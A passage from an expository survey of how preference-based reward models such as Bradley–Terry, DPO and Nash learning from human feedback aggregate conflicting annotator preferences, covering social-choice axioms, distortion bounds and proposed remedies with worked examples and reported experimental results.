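Ge and colleagues give a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing at each position the response that wins the most majority contests among those that a linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This requires solving a series of linear programs over a fixed set of responses instead of minimising an ordinary loss.

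More flexible reward models don't remove the problem entirely. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) construct violations of Pareto optimality for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer. They trace the problem partly to disagreement between annotators, which stops the weights from growing.

They also show that better data can help. Under further assumptions, linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the differences between compared responses have the same length and point equally in all directions, though they can still violate majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each written principle as a voter. With only a few principles, unanimity is common, and a Pareto violation could give the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

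*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) enforces the axioms by adding a separate correction to each response's linear reward, keeping the total correction as small as possible. When majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops enough majority constraints to break it but keeps every unanimous one. New responses have no correction, so a second version also penalises mistakes made by the linear reward alone. On a dataset with labels for each annotator, the resulting linear reward had 16% fewer violations than linear Bradley–Terry, so most violations remained.

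The impossibility theorems show that violations can happen, but not how often they happen in a large language model. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit with balanced comparisons satisfies Pareto optimality but can violate majority consistency.

### How much average utility can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a method's distortion, which is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose half of the achievable utility.

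They assume that each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses with probability σ(c · Δu), where Δu is the difference in value and c measures how careful people are. If each person supplies only one comparison, even unlimited data can't guarantee a distortion below

D = (c/2) · (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c)).

To see why, let c be 5. Suppose 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority chooses the special response almost every time, and the majority rejects it only 62% of the time, so every comparison splits almost exactly 50/50. A slight change in the group sizes makes the split exact. It is then impossible to identify the special response from the labels, although its average value is about 2.5 times that of any other.

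Without a KL constraint, the Bradley–Terry winner has a distortion of at most D². Nash learning from human feedback, a method that uses pairwise preferences without a scalar reward, achieves a distortion of D.

| c | Chance of choosing correctly at the largest gap | Nash learning | Upper bound for Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

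The worst case gets worse as annotators become more careful, because their errors then provide less information about how strong their preferences are. Gölz and colleagues also prove that, for large c, Bradley–Terry's distortion is at least about c, roughly twice that of Nash learning.

A KL constraint can make Bradley–Terry much worse. The following example is a version of their proof with c = 5. Response C makes up 99% of the responses in the comparison data, and A and B make up 0.5% each.

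| Group | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

A beats B in 71% of direct comparisons, but nearly all comparisons involve C. Because of the minority, B beats C 3.6% of the time, while A beats C only 3.2% of the time. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks B above A. This would be harmless if the policy could produce C, but suppose the reference model almost never produces C and gives A and B equal probability. If the constraint lets the policy move freely between A and B, the policy will produce B, which gives about 85% less average utility than A.

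Gölz and colleagues show that this loss can grow exponentially with c. Their example relies on comparison data that differ greatly from the reference model's output, and they leave open how large the loss can be when the two match.

### Remedies and the data they need

The proposed remedies change different parts of the training process.

| Remedy | Extra data | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for differences between people | Pairs of labels from the same person | Order and scale of one reward |
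| Use comparisons on which all groups agree | A label from every group on every pair | Order and scale of one reward |
| Predict a distribution of values | None | Adds a spread to each reward; changes the order if the developer penalises spread |
| Learn a Pareto-optimal set | None, though users must later be matched to a reward | Number of reward functions |
| Separate the labelling criteria | The criterion behind each label | Number of reward functions, and the order once they are combined |
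| Use a pairwise preference model | None, but comparisons must cover the relevant pairs | Removes the single score |

Shirali and colleagues propose the first two for training a policy directly. In a mixed population, the average choice probability differs from the probability at the average reward gap, mainly depending on how much people's gaps vary. Two labels from the same person allow this variance to be estimated and the loss to be approximately corrected. In a small simulation, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise that the average reward did not, and the correction moved the policy towards the average reward.

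An exact method is possible if every group labels every pair. Suppose each group follows the Bradley–Terry model, and Δ_u is group u's reward gap between A and B. The probability that every group chooses A, divided by the probability that every group chooses B, is

Π_u σ(Δ_u) / σ(−Δ_u) = exp(Σ_u Δ_u).

Unanimous comparisons therefore reveal the sum of the gaps, and hence their average. For medium against short summaries, the gaps are 1, −3 and 1, which add up to −1. Short summaries win 73% of unanimous comparisons, although medium ones narrowly win overall.

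But the three groups agree on only 9% of these comparisons, so the developer would need about 32 labels for each usable comparison. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any consistent loss of this direct kind must discard every comparison with disagreement. The alternative is to train a reward model for each group and average the results.

One experiment tested the unanimous loss on Llama 3 8B with three simulated groups that preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. Agreement with the order of average rewards rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The experiment redrew each pair's labels until all three groups agreed, so it didn't measure how much discarding data would hurt the results.

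### Predicting a distribution of values

The models with which Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of mixed criteria, predicting either a mean and variance or probabilities for a fixed set of values, need no information about annotators. They call this method distributional preference learning. The mean-and-variance version minimises

−log Φ( (μ_preferred − μ_other) / √(s²_preferred + s²_other) ),

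where μ and s are a response's predicted mean and standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A response that wins some comparisons easily and loses others unexpectedly gets a large s.

A developer can then rank responses by a low quantile of the distribution instead of the mean. If a helpful but harmful response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, its 1% quantile is −1.33. A safe response with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a 1% quantile of −0.20, so it ranks higher.

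The researchers tested this on Anthropic's mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured ranking accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
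|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the low quantile of the predicted distribution reduced harmful choices by up to about half compared with the standard model, but it also lowered helpfulness accuracy by about two points. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself.

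Ranking by a low quantile doesn't always protect a minority, however. Suppose information about grants makes the 20% of students with low incomes 10 units better off and leaves the rest 1 unit worse off. If silence is worth 0 to everyone, the information has the lower 1% quantile, so the chatbot stays silent. But if, for low-income students, the information is worth 0 and silence is worth −10, silence has the lower quantile, so the chatbot gives the information. Each student would make the same choice in both cases, so the developer can't tell from comparisons which description is right.

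### Learning several reward functions

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that a separate distribution for each response does not record who holds each preference. So over a sequence of actions, a plan that always favours one group can look the same as one that favours each group in turn. They consider this less of a problem when the model gives a single response.

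Their method learns a set of reward functions or policies without group labels:

1. Create a random set of candidates.
2. Shuffle the preference labels and go through them in order, keeping only the candidates that agree with each label. If no remaining candidate agrees, skip the label.
3. Repeat with new shuffles to select a new set, add small random changes, and start again.

Each shuffle prioritizes different labels, so candidates that suit small groups can survive. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report better results than their baselines on simulated navigation, robotics and jailbreak detection.

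They prove that when labels have no noise, the best policy for each group is Pareto optimal with respect to the labels. Their printed definition of Pareto optimality requires the policy to satisfy a label that no other policy satisfies. No policy can meet this requirement when all possible policies are considered, because a slightly changed policy still satisfies the same label. The sensible reading is the ordinary definition, under which no other policy satisfies all the same labels and at least one more.

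A Pareto-optimal set can also contain orders that nobody wants. In the three-response example, a shuffle might begin with "A over B" from one group and "C over A" from the other. Only the order C, A, B satisfies both, and it ranks C above B although every annotator prefers B to C. If the starting set contains all six orders, this happens in about 8% of shuffles. Noisy labels create a similar risk, because a mistake near the start of a shuffle can eliminate good candidates.

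Making the criterion explicit avoids mixing preferences in this way. A developer who records whether each label concerns helpfulness or harmlessness can train two reward models, or give one model the criterion as an input. The first two rows of the jailbreak table show how much information is lost when the data are combined. The developer must still choose how to weigh the criteria, and people who apply the same criterion differently will still disagree.

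### Doing without a single score

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward with a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. If the policies must stay close to a reference model, the same limit applies to both.

Such a policy can represent a cycle. In the earlier example, 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. Without a KL constraint, Nash learning produces a policy that returns A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and no fixed response beats this mixture. In the example without a cycle, the policy always returns A, because a majority prefers A to each alternative.

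Gölz and colleagues' guarantee holds for any reference model, KL limit and mix of comparisons, as long as every pair can appear. Nash learning therefore avoids the failure in which comparisons with C determined the choice between A and B, but it can't recover information that the labels lack. If consistent annotators split 60/40 in the opening example, it chooses A and loses most of the possible average utility. Best-of-N also needs more computation, since comparing 16 candidates with one another takes 120 pairwise judgements instead of 16 scores.

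### The case for the ordinary loss

A developer who keeps the Bradley–Terry loss gets a recognised voting rule from the eighteenth century. The loss needs no annotator identities, works with one comparison per person and can be minimised by ordinary gradient descent. The rule also limits the influence of extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous. Prices and graded ratings measure how much people care, but they also let people exaggerate, whereas a dishonest choice counts as only one comparison.

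The win-rate order often agrees with the alternatives, particularly when no response divides people more than the others. Even in Shirali and colleagues' experiment with three conflicting groups, the ordinary reward model ordered 89.6% of test pairs the same way the average reward did.

They found a similar pattern in opinion surveys. They estimated political groups' preferences on 1,519 Pew Research Center questions and checked whether changing the mix of alternatives could change the win-rate order. It could for 306 questions (20%), and it could change the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the probability from some alternatives to others was enough to change the order. This suggests that the win-rate order is stable on most questions but sensitive to the mix of alternatives on a substantial minority, though these are survey answers rather than chatbot responses.

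Comparing the win-rate order with the majority order on contested prompts could reveal some of the fragile cases, but not a case like the Pell Grants, where both orders favour the high-income majority. To detect such a case, the developer would need to know who benefits from each response and by how much.
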